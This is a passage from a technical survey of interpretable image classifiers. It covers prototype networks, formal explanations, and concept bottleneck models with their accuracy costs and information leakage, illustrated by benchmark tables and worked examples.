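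The table gives accuracy on birds and the evidence retained after Tomczyk and colleagues painted over each part with the photograph's mean colour. ProtoPNet here has a transformer encoder. PDiscoFormer divides every image into a fixed set of parts learned in training, and SOP encodes groups of patches separately and adds up their evidence. SOP used photographs cropped to the bird, while the other models used uncropped ones.

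| Model | Normal | Parts alone | Parts alone, retrained | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 66.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 85.6 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 11.6 |

For every model except SOP, isolation lowers accuracy by 33 to 82 points. ProtoViT, which restored projection so that its prototypes would be real patches, falls almost to chance. Tomczyk and colleagues also repeated the pixel test with blurring and with noise. Across the three methods, the five models retain 62 to 108% of a part's evidence after its pixels are removed. A figure above 100% means that the evidence for the part increased when it was removed. Blurring preserves colours, so some of the evidence that remains after it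 may be genuine, but covering a wing with a uniform colour leaves no trace of the wing.

The conflation figures for these models range from 8 to 52%, and the low ones need careful interpretation. ProtoViT's figure is only 9.8% with the mean colour, although the model retains 82.5% of its evidence. Its explained regions cover 16% of the photograph, and the conflation test removes only the other explained regions, so the remaining 84% stays visible and can still supply the evidence.

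A model trained on whole photographs has never seen an isolated wing, so its accuracy may drop partly because the input is unfamiliar. Tomczyk and colleagues accept that this affects the size of the drop, and warn against reading that size as the share of the decision that leaks. Several checks suggest that unfamiliar input doesn't explain the whole drop. Encoding the entire photograph as one isolated region reproduces almost all the normal accuracies, so the procedure itself does little harm. Even after retraining on isolated parts, ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT remain 29, 41 and 67 points below their normal accuracy on birds, respectively. ProtoViT's drop is partly due to its small regions, but it still reached only 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues retrained it with larger ones.

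PDiscoFormer is a partial exception. After retraining, it comes within 3.7 points of its normal accuracy, so its parts can support most of its decisions even though the original model did not use them that way. SOP does better alone than it did before, because its groups were already separate and it gained from the extra training. But its groups overlap almost completely, so a reader can learn little from them about which region mattered.

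With a larger encoder, the evidence can lie in patches that the explanation labels as background. Zhu and colleagues' model was tested using an encoder with more than a billion parameters. When encoded alone, the patches it assigned to the bird identified the species only 9.3% of the time, while those it assigned to the background did so 90.0% of the time. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the background supplies evidence that the explanation credits to the bird. Scenery alone seems unlikely to distinguish 200 species so well, so the "background" patches probably included some of the bird, but the explanation would be wrong in either case.

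The experiments also supply a missing accuracy figure for ProtoViT. Ma and colleagues had tested it on cropped birds and compared it with black boxes tested on whole photographs, where it appeared almost two points more accurate. When ProtoViT with the CaiT encoder is also tested on whole photographs, it scores 82.5%, about one and a half points below the 83.95% that Xue and colleagues had measured for the plain encoder.

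### A classifier made of isolated parts

In response to their own audit, Tomczyk and colleagues built a classifier called IsoPartFormer, in which the evidence attributed to one part cannot come from another. It first separates the bird from the background and divides it into up to six parts, using a frozen encoder and no hand-marked labels. The part numbers are consistent across images, so part 3 might be the breast and belly in every photograph. The main encoder then processes each part alone. Some evidence lies in combinations, such as a black head above a yellow breast, so the model also encodes each pair of parts together, which means 15 pairs for a bird with six parts.

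Each species has one learned prototype for every part and one for every pair. The model compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. For species c, part k contributes

contribution = s × w × (cosine similarity - 1)

where s is a scale learned in training and w is the share of the bird that the part covers. A perfect match contributes 0 and anything less subtracts from the total. Suppose s is 10 and the breast covers 30% of the bird. A cosine similarity of 0.9 with the clay-colored sparrow's breast prototype contributes -0.3, and one of 0.6 with the Brewer's sparrow's contributes -1.2. The breast therefore favours the clay-colored sparrow by 0.9. Pairs contribute in the same way, except that they all have equal weight. The species' logit is exactly the sum of these terms, and once the division into parts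 is fixed, no pixel outside a part can change that part's term.

Tomczyk and colleagues trained the same model with full attention, so that its parts could exchange information, and also trained its encoder as an ordinary black box. These are the accuracies with their largest encoder:

| Dataset | Black box | Full attention | Isolated parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 92.1 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Aircraft | 93.3 | 94.6 | 91.5 |
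| Cars | 95.1 | 95.0 | 93.3 |

Isolation lowers accuracy here by 0.7 to 3.1 points compared with full attention, and by up to 3.2 with a smaller encoder. The capability tax, which is measured against the black box, is 0.2 to 1.8 points. On cars, errors rise by over a third, from 4.9 to 6.7 per hundred photographs. The model also needs 3.5 times as much computation per image as the black box. With the smaller encoder it needs about 33 times as much, because finding the parts still requires the large encoder.

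IsoPartFormer's reported contributions predict what happens when a part is removed. Tomczyk and colleagues ranked each bird's parts by reported contribution and by the effect of removing them, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. IsoPartFormer scored 0.94, and none of the other models scored above 0.34. For the 0.94 figure, the researchers dropped the part's tokens from the input, which suits a model that takes in parts separately. When they painted over the part's pixels instead, the correlation was 0.90.

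Another test swaps parts between birds. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave a Brewer's blackbird the red-shouldered wing of a red-winged blackbird, the model changed its answer to red-winged blackbird. The original explanation, with only the term for the swapped part replaced, predicts the new decision every time. In the version with full attention, the transplanted part still favoured the original species in 86% of edits, because the encoder represented it in the context of the original bird. In the isolated version, this happened in 3% of edits.

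The guarantee applies only after the model has divided the photograph into parts, and the model uses the whole image to do that. When Tomczyk and colleagues put a bird on a different background and let the model find the parts again, its prediction changed for 21.5% of images, slightly more than with full attention (18.5%). When they painted over parts with the mean colour and let it find the parts again, the rank correlation fell to 0.62. The model also sometimes mistakes background for bird. In a few photographs of hummingbirds, it includes the feeder in the bird's parts and can then use it as evidence. The model appears to learn little from the outlines of the parts. With every part painted over and only the shapes left, the model with isolated parts identified 0.7% of the birds, barely above chance, compared with 37.5% for full attention.

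IsoPartFormer's explanations don't show how the network processes the pixels within each part of a bird. The encoder turns all the pixels of the breast, for example, into one list of numbers, and the explanation gives a single value for the breast. When IsoPartFormer mistook a common tern for an elegant tern, its explanation attributed more than half of the evidence to the body. This locates the mistake but doesn't show whether colour, shape or feather pattern caused it.

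IsoPartFormer doesn't make the comparison with prototypes any easier to interpret than before. It learns its prototypes without projecting them onto training patches, so the display shows the closest training parts instead. Although over 99% of the five nearest parts belong to the right species, this doesn't identify the feature they share. Isolation guarantees where in the image the evidence comes from, but the encoder could still give an isolated eye and a headlight similar representations.

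### How many prototypes guarantee an answer?

Even if every match it shows is sound, ProtoPNet may leave out others that could have changed the answer. It typically shows only the highest-scoring prototypes, often ten. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked how many it would have to show to guarantee the answer. An abductive explanation is a set of conditions, true of the input, under which the model always gives the same class. Earlier work stated these conditions in terms of pixels, but Soria and colleagues use prototype similarities, which are easier to read and take much less computation to check.

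Their example is a classifier for two penguins with five prototypes:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying and adding gives the emperor 47 points and the royal penguin 115. An explanation that shows only the top match would be "royal beak, 8", which implies that no other prototype scored higher. A second picture with scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 would get the same explanation, but the emperor would win by 137 to 115.

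Adding the neck patch's score of 3 to the explanation solves this problem. The three prototypes not shown can then score at most 3 each. The best case for the emperor is 3 for its beak, 3 for the back and belly, and 0 for the royal crest. That gives the emperor 81 points and the royal penguin 95, so the network will classify any picture that fits the two displayed scores as a royal penguin. The general method likewise adds prototypes, highest score first, until the predicted class would win even in the worst case.

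Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven datasets and counted how many prototypes an explanation needs to guarantee the predicted class. Only handwritten digits needed fewer than ten on average, at 8.8. Car models needed 25, birds needed 239, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday categories, needed 897 out of at most 1,000 prototypes in the model. The researchers conclude that nearly all the usual explanations, which list the top ten prototypes, are misleading, meaning that another input could fit the same explanation and receive a different class.

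That standard is very strict because its worst case lets every hidden score vary independently, even in combinations that no real photograph would produce. A shorter explanation may therefore be enough in practice. A second method uses the triangle inequality to rule out some of these combinations, since one displayed distance limits many hidden ones. If a patch is at distance 1 from a sparrow prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a gull prototype, then the patch must be at least 4 away from the gull prototype.

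This method counts pairs of one image patch and one prototype, and each bird photograph has 98,000 such pairs. For correctly classified birds, it needed 671 pairs on average, while the simpler method needed the equivalent of 10,632. Even 671 pairs is far more than anyone would read to identify a bird.

Wrong answers needed much longer explanations. The simpler method used 12 prototypes for a correctly classified car and 141 for a misclassified one. For misclassified birds, the triangle method could guarantee the model's answer only by listing all 98,000 pairs. Soria and colleagues suggest that an explanation's length could indicate that the model is uncertain.

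## How does a concept bottleneck decide, and what accuracy does it give up?

A concept bottleneck gives each score a name, whereas a prototype's picture does not show which feature produced the match. To identify a bird, the network first estimates whether it has black wings, a hooked beak and so on, then computes the species from those estimates alone. Researchers built face and animal recognisers this way in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon outperformed them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to hold one number per concept and training those numbers to match concept labels.

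### From input to concepts to answer

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into k concept scores and f computes the answer from those scores. In the terms used for prototype models, g covers both the encoder and the readable layer, and f is the output layer. The output layer is usually a weighted sum. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that this lets a person see which concepts matter most for the answer.

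Every training example needs the correct concepts c as well as the correct answer y. Let L_C be the penalty for wrong concept scores and L_Y the penalty for a wrong answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training:

- *Independent*: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimises L_Y(f(c), y). During training f sees only true concepts, but in use it receives the estimates from g.
- *Sequential*: g learns in the same way, and f then minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so it can adapt to the usual errors in the estimates.
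- *Joint*: g and f learn together by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

The weight λ sets how heavily joint training penalizes errors in the concepts. When λ = 0, nothing ties the k numbers to their names, so the model is a black box with a narrow layer in the middle. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. At intermediate values, the scores can drift from their stated meaning wherever that improves the answers, which is one source of leakage.

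Because the input affects the answer only through the scores, a person can intervene by correcting a score and letting f recompute the answer. Suppose a model grades knee arthritis from 0 to 3 by adding 0.6 times its score for joint-space narrowing to 0.5 times its score for bone spurs. It gives an X-ray 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, so the grade is 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6. A radiologist sees that the apparent spurs are an image artefact and sets that score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.6 without any retraining.

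A black-box model has no single number for bone spurs that a user could change. Koh and colleagues tried to recover concepts from the internal numbers of an ordinary bird classifier and got 9.3% of them wrong, compared with 3.4% or less for the bottlenecks. Even if they had recovered the concepts accurately, that would not have shown how to change one concept without changing others.

### Accuracy on X-rays and birds

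Koh and colleagues tested the three schemes on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten concepts that radiologists had scored. The second was identifying the 200 bird species using 112 yes-or-no concepts. The X-ray column gives the root mean square error, a typical distance from the correct grade on the 0-to-3 scale. The bird column gives the percentage of photographs misclassified.

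| Training | X-ray error | Bird errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Black box | 0.441 | 17.5 |

On X-rays, the concept bottlenecks do no worse than the black box, and two are slightly better. This task suits the method unusually well because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On birds, accuracy drops by 2.4 points with joint training and by over 6 points with the other two training schemes.

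The bird comparison also slightly favors the bottlenecks, because they learned from concept labels that the black box never received. Koh and colleagues trained another ordinary network to predict the concepts as a side task, without routing its answer through them. With the same labels as the bottlenecks, this network misclassified 16.2% of the birds, 3.7 percentage points less than the joint model.

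The bird errors come from misjudged concepts. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them. Each species therefore has its own fixed profile, and a model that got all 112 concepts right could name every bird. The independent model gets 3.4% of concepts wrong, about four per photograph, which is evidently enough to confuse similar species.

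Interventions can repair this kind of error. Koh and colleagues simulated them by replacing predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. On X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to produce a large gain. The bird results are optimistic because they assume that the person never misjudges a feature and that all birds of a species look alike.

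The training scheme that performs best on its own does not always perform best when a person intervenes to correct its concepts. The independent model gained most from interventions because its output layer had been trained on true concepts. A joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01 became slightly worse when Koh and colleagues corrected its concepts, because its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. On birds, the joint model's output layer used raw concept scores, which had no fixed range. Converting them to probabilities first made interventions more effective but raised the error rate from 19.9% to 22.4%.

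### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Correcting concept values cannot add information that the listed concepts don't cover. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of classifying reptiles without the concept "scales". Suppose the only concepts are "four legs" and "long tail", and half the photographs show lizards and half show salamanders, which are amphibians. Both animals have four legs and a long tail, so every photograph has the same concept values. The output layer must therefore give the same answer for every photograph, and it will be right for half of them.

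Mutual information puts a number on what is missing. It measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The quantity that matters here is how much the input X still reveals about the answer Y to someone who already knows the concepts C:

I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) - H(Y|X,C)

H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the answer left once the concepts are known, and H(Y|X,C) is the uncertainty left after also seeing the photograph. For the lizards and salamanders, the concepts leave one bit of uncertainty, which the photograph removes because the scales are visible. The difference, I(Y;X|C), is therefore one bit. A list of concepts is complete only when this difference is zero.

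Training cannot remove the shortfall, because even if a better g detects legs and tails more reliably, no f can turn identical inputs into different answers. In general, if the penalty is the standard one, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the lowest average penalty any output layer can reach from the true concepts is H(Y|C). This limit depends on the concept list and the data, so the only ways to lower it are to add concepts or to let other information reach the output.

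Espinosa Zarlenga shows the effect in bird photographs by keeping only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck correctly identifies the bird in 47.6% of the photographs. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers does so in 73.3%, so the 22 concepts leave out much of the useful information in the photographs.

The more recent *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compares six kinds of concept model with a black box, all using a ResNet-50 encoder. Three of the concept models are "hard", meaning they reduce each concept to yes or no before the output layer. The other three are "soft" and pass on graded scores or longer lists of numbers. Pascal-Part, like PartImageNet, contains photographs of varied objects with labelled parts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

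| Dataset | Concepts per class | Hard | Soft | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.56 | 72–73 | 70–74 | 73 |
| PartImageNet | 0.25 | 9–10 | 71–75 | 77 |
| Pascal-Part | 4 | 52–70 | 80–83 | 89 |

On birds, the accuracy loss has almost disappeared. PartImageNet's concept list, however, is incomplete. It has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts. As a result, the hard models get nine in ten answers wrong even though they detect 98% of the concepts correctly. Even an output layer trained on the true concepts reaches only about 12% accuracy. The soft models reach 71 to 75%, so most of their accuracy must come from leakage.

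Accuracy depends on the training method as well as on how complete the concepts are. On Pascal-Part, the three hard models use the same concepts, but their accuracy ranges from 52 to 70%. The model with the best accuracy on birds (74%) and Pascal-Part (83%) gets only 72% and 77% of its concepts right, while the others get at least 95%.

### Concepts written by a language model

Labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work. The bird task uses 112 labels for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 1.3 million, and the X-ray task uses about 364,000 from radiologists. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that each new concept also requires new manual labels. Koh and colleagues found that this work was partly offset on the X-ray task, where a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the X-rays did about as well as the black box trained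 on all of them. There was no comparable reduction in training data for birds.

The first large-scale alternatives used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to write the concepts. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, then scored how well each concept fitted each picture. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) built bottlenecks this way for 11 datasets. With one training picture per class, these bottlenecks were 11.7% more accurate than black-box classifiers, and with more pictures the two were comparably accurate. The concepts probably helped most with few pictures because GPT-3 supplied knowledge about the classes that the pictures could not.

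Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, extended the approach to any image encoder. They asked GPT-3 for the features that identify each class, the things usually seen near it and the broader categories it belongs to. They removed concepts that were too long, nearly identical to a class name, duplicated or absent from the training pictures. They then trained a concept layer so that each concept's score would rise and fall with CLIP's score across the pictures, and dropped concepts for which this failed. The output layer used about 25 to 35 concepts per class.

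Across five datasets, the resulting models were 2.4 to 5.0 percentage points less accurate than the black boxes. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the black box. Part of this loss comes from the sparse output layer, which keeps the explanations short. A black box with an equally sparse output layer but no concepts scored 74.4%.

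Newer encoders have reduced the accuracy gap, but the choice of scoring model matters as much. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared concept models with a plain linear classifier on the same encoder, using 100 ImageNet categories. With a ResNet encoder and a scoring model called SAIL, the concept model reached 85.6% and the plain classifier 91.3%. Replacing SAIL with another scoring model, SigLIP, raised the concept model to 90.1%. The list of concepts stayed the same, so an incomplete list cannot explain all of the original 5.7-point gap. With the strongest encoder and SigLIP, the concept model reached 96.1% and the plain classifier 96.6%.

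Recognising scenes was harder. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of place, Tapli and colleagues' model scored 35.4% with ResNet and SAIL, compared with 47.3% for the plain classifier. Their models include a non-linear step before the concept scores, which many label-free models omit. Without it, the concept layer and the output layer combine into a single linear calculation. Random strings of letters then work as well as real concepts, so high accuracy from such a model is not evidence that the concepts matter.

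### Concepts extracted from the network itself

A language model that has never seen the training images can choose poor concepts. For skin lesions, its suggestions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead take the concepts from a black-box network already trained for the task. They expect the patterns it has learned to be easier to detect and more useful for prediction.

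They begin with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the encoder's numbers into a new, usually longer list and then reconstructs the original numbers from it. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and activity in the new list, so only a few entries are active for any picture. Ideally, each entry then responds to one recognisable pattern. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model that accepts images, proposes a name for each entry based on ten pictures that strongly activate it and ten that do not.

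The name is only a hypothesis about what the entry detects, so De Santis and colleagues train a new concept layer instead of using the entry itself as the concept score. They train it on up to 1,000 pictures that GPT-4.1 has labelled for whether the named concept is present. The model's answer is a sparse weighted sum of the new layer's concept scores.

They also control the length of the explanations, measured as the average number of concepts needed to account for 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. The table gives each model's accuracy when that number is 5, and its average accuracy over settings from 5 to 30.

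| Task | Black box | Oikarinen and colleagues, 5 | De Santis and colleagues, 5 | De Santis and colleagues, 5–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7 | 58.1 | 73.7 | 74.2 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4 | 61.4 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 62.2 | 72.2 | 73.6 |

With five concepts, the extracted-concept models lose 3.0 to 6.6 points of accuracy, while the label-free models lose 14 to 19. The last column deserves less weight because on birds, with ten or more concepts per explanation, random words did about as well as the real concepts. An Engineers Ireland article on the work quotes De Santis as saying that "black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours".

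Changing the value of an extracted concept can correct a model's prediction. In one case, the model misclassified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma because it scored "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" as present. Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller loss of accuracy. Its method also starts from a sparse autoencoder, but adds the concepts one at a time. In each round, it searches for images on which the predictions of the concept model and a black-box teacher differ most, then adds the concept that best explains the difference. Over six image datasets, the finished models use 145 concepts on average and score 0.4 points below their teachers. On two text datasets, with about 100 concepts each, they come within 0.2 points of a teacher trained for the task.

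Several of the image tasks are easy, with only 10 to 20 classes, and the teachers are small networks on a frozen encoder, so a fully trained black box might do better. Stammer and colleagues name their concepts only after selecting them. Because the concepts are chosen to match the teacher, the bottleneck will reproduce any misleading shortcut the teacher relies on. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

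### What the labels cost now

Machine labelling is cheap. De Santis and colleagues paid about 16 cents to name and label each concept, or roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. But GPT-4.1's labels can be wrong, and the researchers had no human labels to check them against. Their concept scores agree fairly well with GPT-4.1's labels. When GPT-4.1 labelled one bird picture as having a concept and another as lacking it, the first picture scored higher on that concept about 90% of the time, compared with 81% for skin lesions.

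Where human labels exist for comparison, the label-free approach detects concepts poorly. Moreau and colleagues found that it made the largest concept-detection errors of all the methods they tested. A compromise is to correct the machine's labels with a few human ones. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) describes a method that starts with 40 hand-labelled examples, spreads their information to other examples, and then requests labels for the most uncertain concepts.

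Models may need fewer concept labels to give accurate answers than to detect the concepts accurately. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), models with concept labels for only 5 to 50% of their training images stayed within 1.6 points of the accuracy they reached with all the labels, but they kept getting better at detecting the concepts as the share of labelled images grew.

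## What leaks through a concept bottleneck, and how is it measured?

Leakage can give away the whole answer even when the model detects every concept correctly. Suppose a jointly trained bottleneck has to tell clay-colored sparrows from Brewer's sparrows, in equal numbers, and one of its concepts is "facing left". Half the birds of each species face left, so the true concept is no help in identifying them. The model gives these scores:

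| | Clay-colored sparrow | Brewer's sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Facing left | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Facing right | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "facing left", the model is right every time. But the exact score also identifies the species, since 0.9 and 0.3 occur only for clay-colored sparrows and 0.7 and 0.1 only for Brewer's. The true concept has 0 bits of mutual information with the species, while the score has the full 1 bit, which rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes.

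A weighted sum using only the facing-left score could not separate the species, because the clay-colored values lie on either side of 0.7, which is a Brewer's value. Adding a second concept could make this possible. Concept lists often include mutually exclusive properties, such as a separate yes-or-no concept for each wing colour. Suppose this model also has a "facing right" score that is always exactly 0 or 1. Then the facing-left score plus 0.6 times the facing-right score is 0.9 for every clay-colored sparrow and 0.7 for every Brewer's sparrow, so a cut-off at 0.8 always identifies the species correctly.

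A person who read this output layer would wrongly conclude that the direction a bird faces helps identify its species. Correcting the scores would also lower the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%. If the person replaced each facing-left score with its true value, the sum would be 1.0 for birds facing left and 0.6 for birds facing right, so the model would call every left-facing bird a clay-colored sparrow.

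### The first evidence

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage in the knee X-ray task by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. One concept predicts little about the grade of arthritis, so a model that used only that concept should do badly. For comparison, they gave an output layer the true value of the same concept. The table shows the typical error in the grade, first as a range across the ten concepts used one at a time, then with all ten together.

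| What the output layer receives | One concept | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Scores, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Scores, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |

With joint training, a model that uses one concept predicts the grade almost as well as one that uses ten. This is clearest for the tenth concept, whose true value was among the least useful for predicting the grade, with an error of 0.80, but whose jointly trained score gave the lowest error of any single concept, 0.44. The encoder had evidently put an estimate of the grade into that single score.

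Sequential and independent training stayed much closer to the true values, though the sequential models still beat the true concept in nine of the ten cases, by up to 0.09. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only scheme that works as its designers intend.

Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps of the pixels behind individual concept scores for birds. For "wing pattern" the map covered the whole bird, and for "leg color" none of the methods they tried picked out the leg. This happened with independent training too, where the concept predictor never sees a species label. A likely reason is that all birds of a species have the same concept labels in this dataset, so a network can predict the wing pattern by recognising the species from its head. They warn that saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept models, so the maps are weaker evidence than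 the X-ray errors.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage can occur without joint training. Their model classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image, and an output layer given those values could only guess, with 50% accuracy. They trained the model sequentially, so the concept predictor learned without any information about odd and even, yet the output layer trained on its predictions reached 69% accuracy.

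Information leaks because a soft (graded) score depends on how far the picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 with an open top is closer to that boundary than a 0, so it may score 0.02 where the 0 scores 0.0001. Both scores mean "no", but the output layer can learn to use the difference between them, which reflects the digit's shape. Sequential training does not prevent this, because the output layer still learns from those scores.

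This works even when the concepts are meaningless. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of possible pictures and defined each "concept" as lying on one side of a boundary. The task was again to predict whether a digit was odd or even, this time for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Random concepts | From true values | From soft scores |
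|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A similar network working directly from the pixels reached 99%. The soft scores of 100 meaningless concepts recover most of that accuracy. The true values of those concepts also do far better than chance, because enough yes-or-no facts about where a picture lies narrow down what it shows. Rounding the scores would therefore remove the gap between the two columns, but it would not make the concepts meaningful.

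The digits experiment shows that a concept's score can predict the answer well even when the concept itself has no relation to the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of diagnosing Parkinson's disease from movement data with the concept "increased tremors". If the tremor score predicts the disease well, a doctor might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that increased tremors and the disease go together in these patients.

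### Two kinds of leakage

Leakage can concern the answer or another concept. Parisini and colleagues call the first concepts-task leakage and the second interconcept leakage, and define a score for each. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the answer. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2026 comparison of concept models, describes the two scores as averages of the following differences, the first over all concepts and the second over all pairs of concepts:

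CTL (concepts-task leakage) = average of I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)

ICL (interconcept leakage) = average of I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)

The information in the true concepts has to be subtracted because only the excess counts as leakage. "Black wings" should carry information about the species, and "black wings" and "black tail" should carry information about each other because they often occur together. In the sparrow example, the facing-left score carries 1 bit of excess information about the species and the facing-right score carries none, so the average is 0.5 bits.

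A leak between concepts can be just as large and much harder to notice. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) built such a leak by hand with five yes-or-no concepts. Every absent concept scored between 0 and 0.05, and every present one between 0.95 and 1, so all five scores looked confident and correct. The team divided each range into 16 slots about 0.003 wide, one for every combination of the other four concepts, and placed each score in the matching slot. Anyone who knows which slot stands for which combination can read all five concepts from any one score.

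Such a leak matters when someone corrects a concept. If the "striped crown" score also contains information about the breast, and the output layer uses it, correcting the crown score erases that information. Parisini and colleagues report that CTL and ICL strongly predict how models behave under interventions, and do so better than earlier measures.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had found the same connection between leakage and harmful corrections, using their own measure of leakage. They trained two bottlenecks on dSprites, a set of simple computer-drawn shapes. One passed on probabilities and the other raw scores. The two had similar accuracy on both concepts and answers. Correcting randomly chosen concepts improved the first model but made the second, which had much more leakage, significantly worse.

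The comparison was not quite fair because a raw score has no obvious "true" value to insert, so the researchers had used a very low or very high value from the range each score normally took. For a fairer test, they compared two raw-score models that differed only in the size of the output network. Corrections harmed the model with the smaller output network, which again leaked more.

### What makes a model leak

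When the list of concepts is incomplete, training strongly pushes the encoder to pass the missing information through the scores for the listed concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent yes-or-no concepts and an answer that was "yes" when at least two were present, but left the third concept out of the bottleneck. The true values of the other two determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, a guess is right half the time, so the best possible accuracy from those values is 75%. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two scores exceeded 90%.

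To test whether the scores leaked the missing concept, they tried to predict it from each score. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the concept ranks above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Each of the two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts were unrelated in the data. With all three concepts in the bottleneck, the AUC for predicting one concept from another's score was still about 0.65, so including every concept reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

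Mahinpei and colleagues also tried giving the model a third, unlabelled number that it could use for the missing concept. The model did not reliably use it that way, and the two named scores still leaked.

In the same experiment, every setting of λ, the weight on concept errors, up to 0.1 gave high accuracy with leakage, while large values made accuracy drop sharply. This drop is expected because a concept is missing, which limits accuracy without leakage to 75%.

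A bottleneck with a complete list of concepts can still leak if the output layer is too simple to use them. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the true values can express that rule, because having both concepts would have to count for less than having one. Joint training can solve this by shifting the scores. The model might score both concepts 0.6 when both are present, both 0.1 when neither is, and 0.9 and 0.4 when only one is. All the scores are right when rounded at 0.5, and their sums are 1.2, 0.2 and 1.3 respectively. A cut-off at 1.25 gives the correct answer, but the encoder has done the reasoning that the output layer appears to do.

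Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, in a bottleneck whose concepts were unrelated to each other, leakage rose and concept accuracy fell as either the concept encoder or the output network got smaller. The size of the concept encoder mattered more.

The range of the concept scores also affects how much leaks, though few readers of an explanation would think to ask about it. In a small artificial task by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts gave the right answer 74.5% of the time, while raw scores from a sequentially trained model gave it 95.9% of the time. With the same data and concepts, squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%, because it compresses differences among confident scores.

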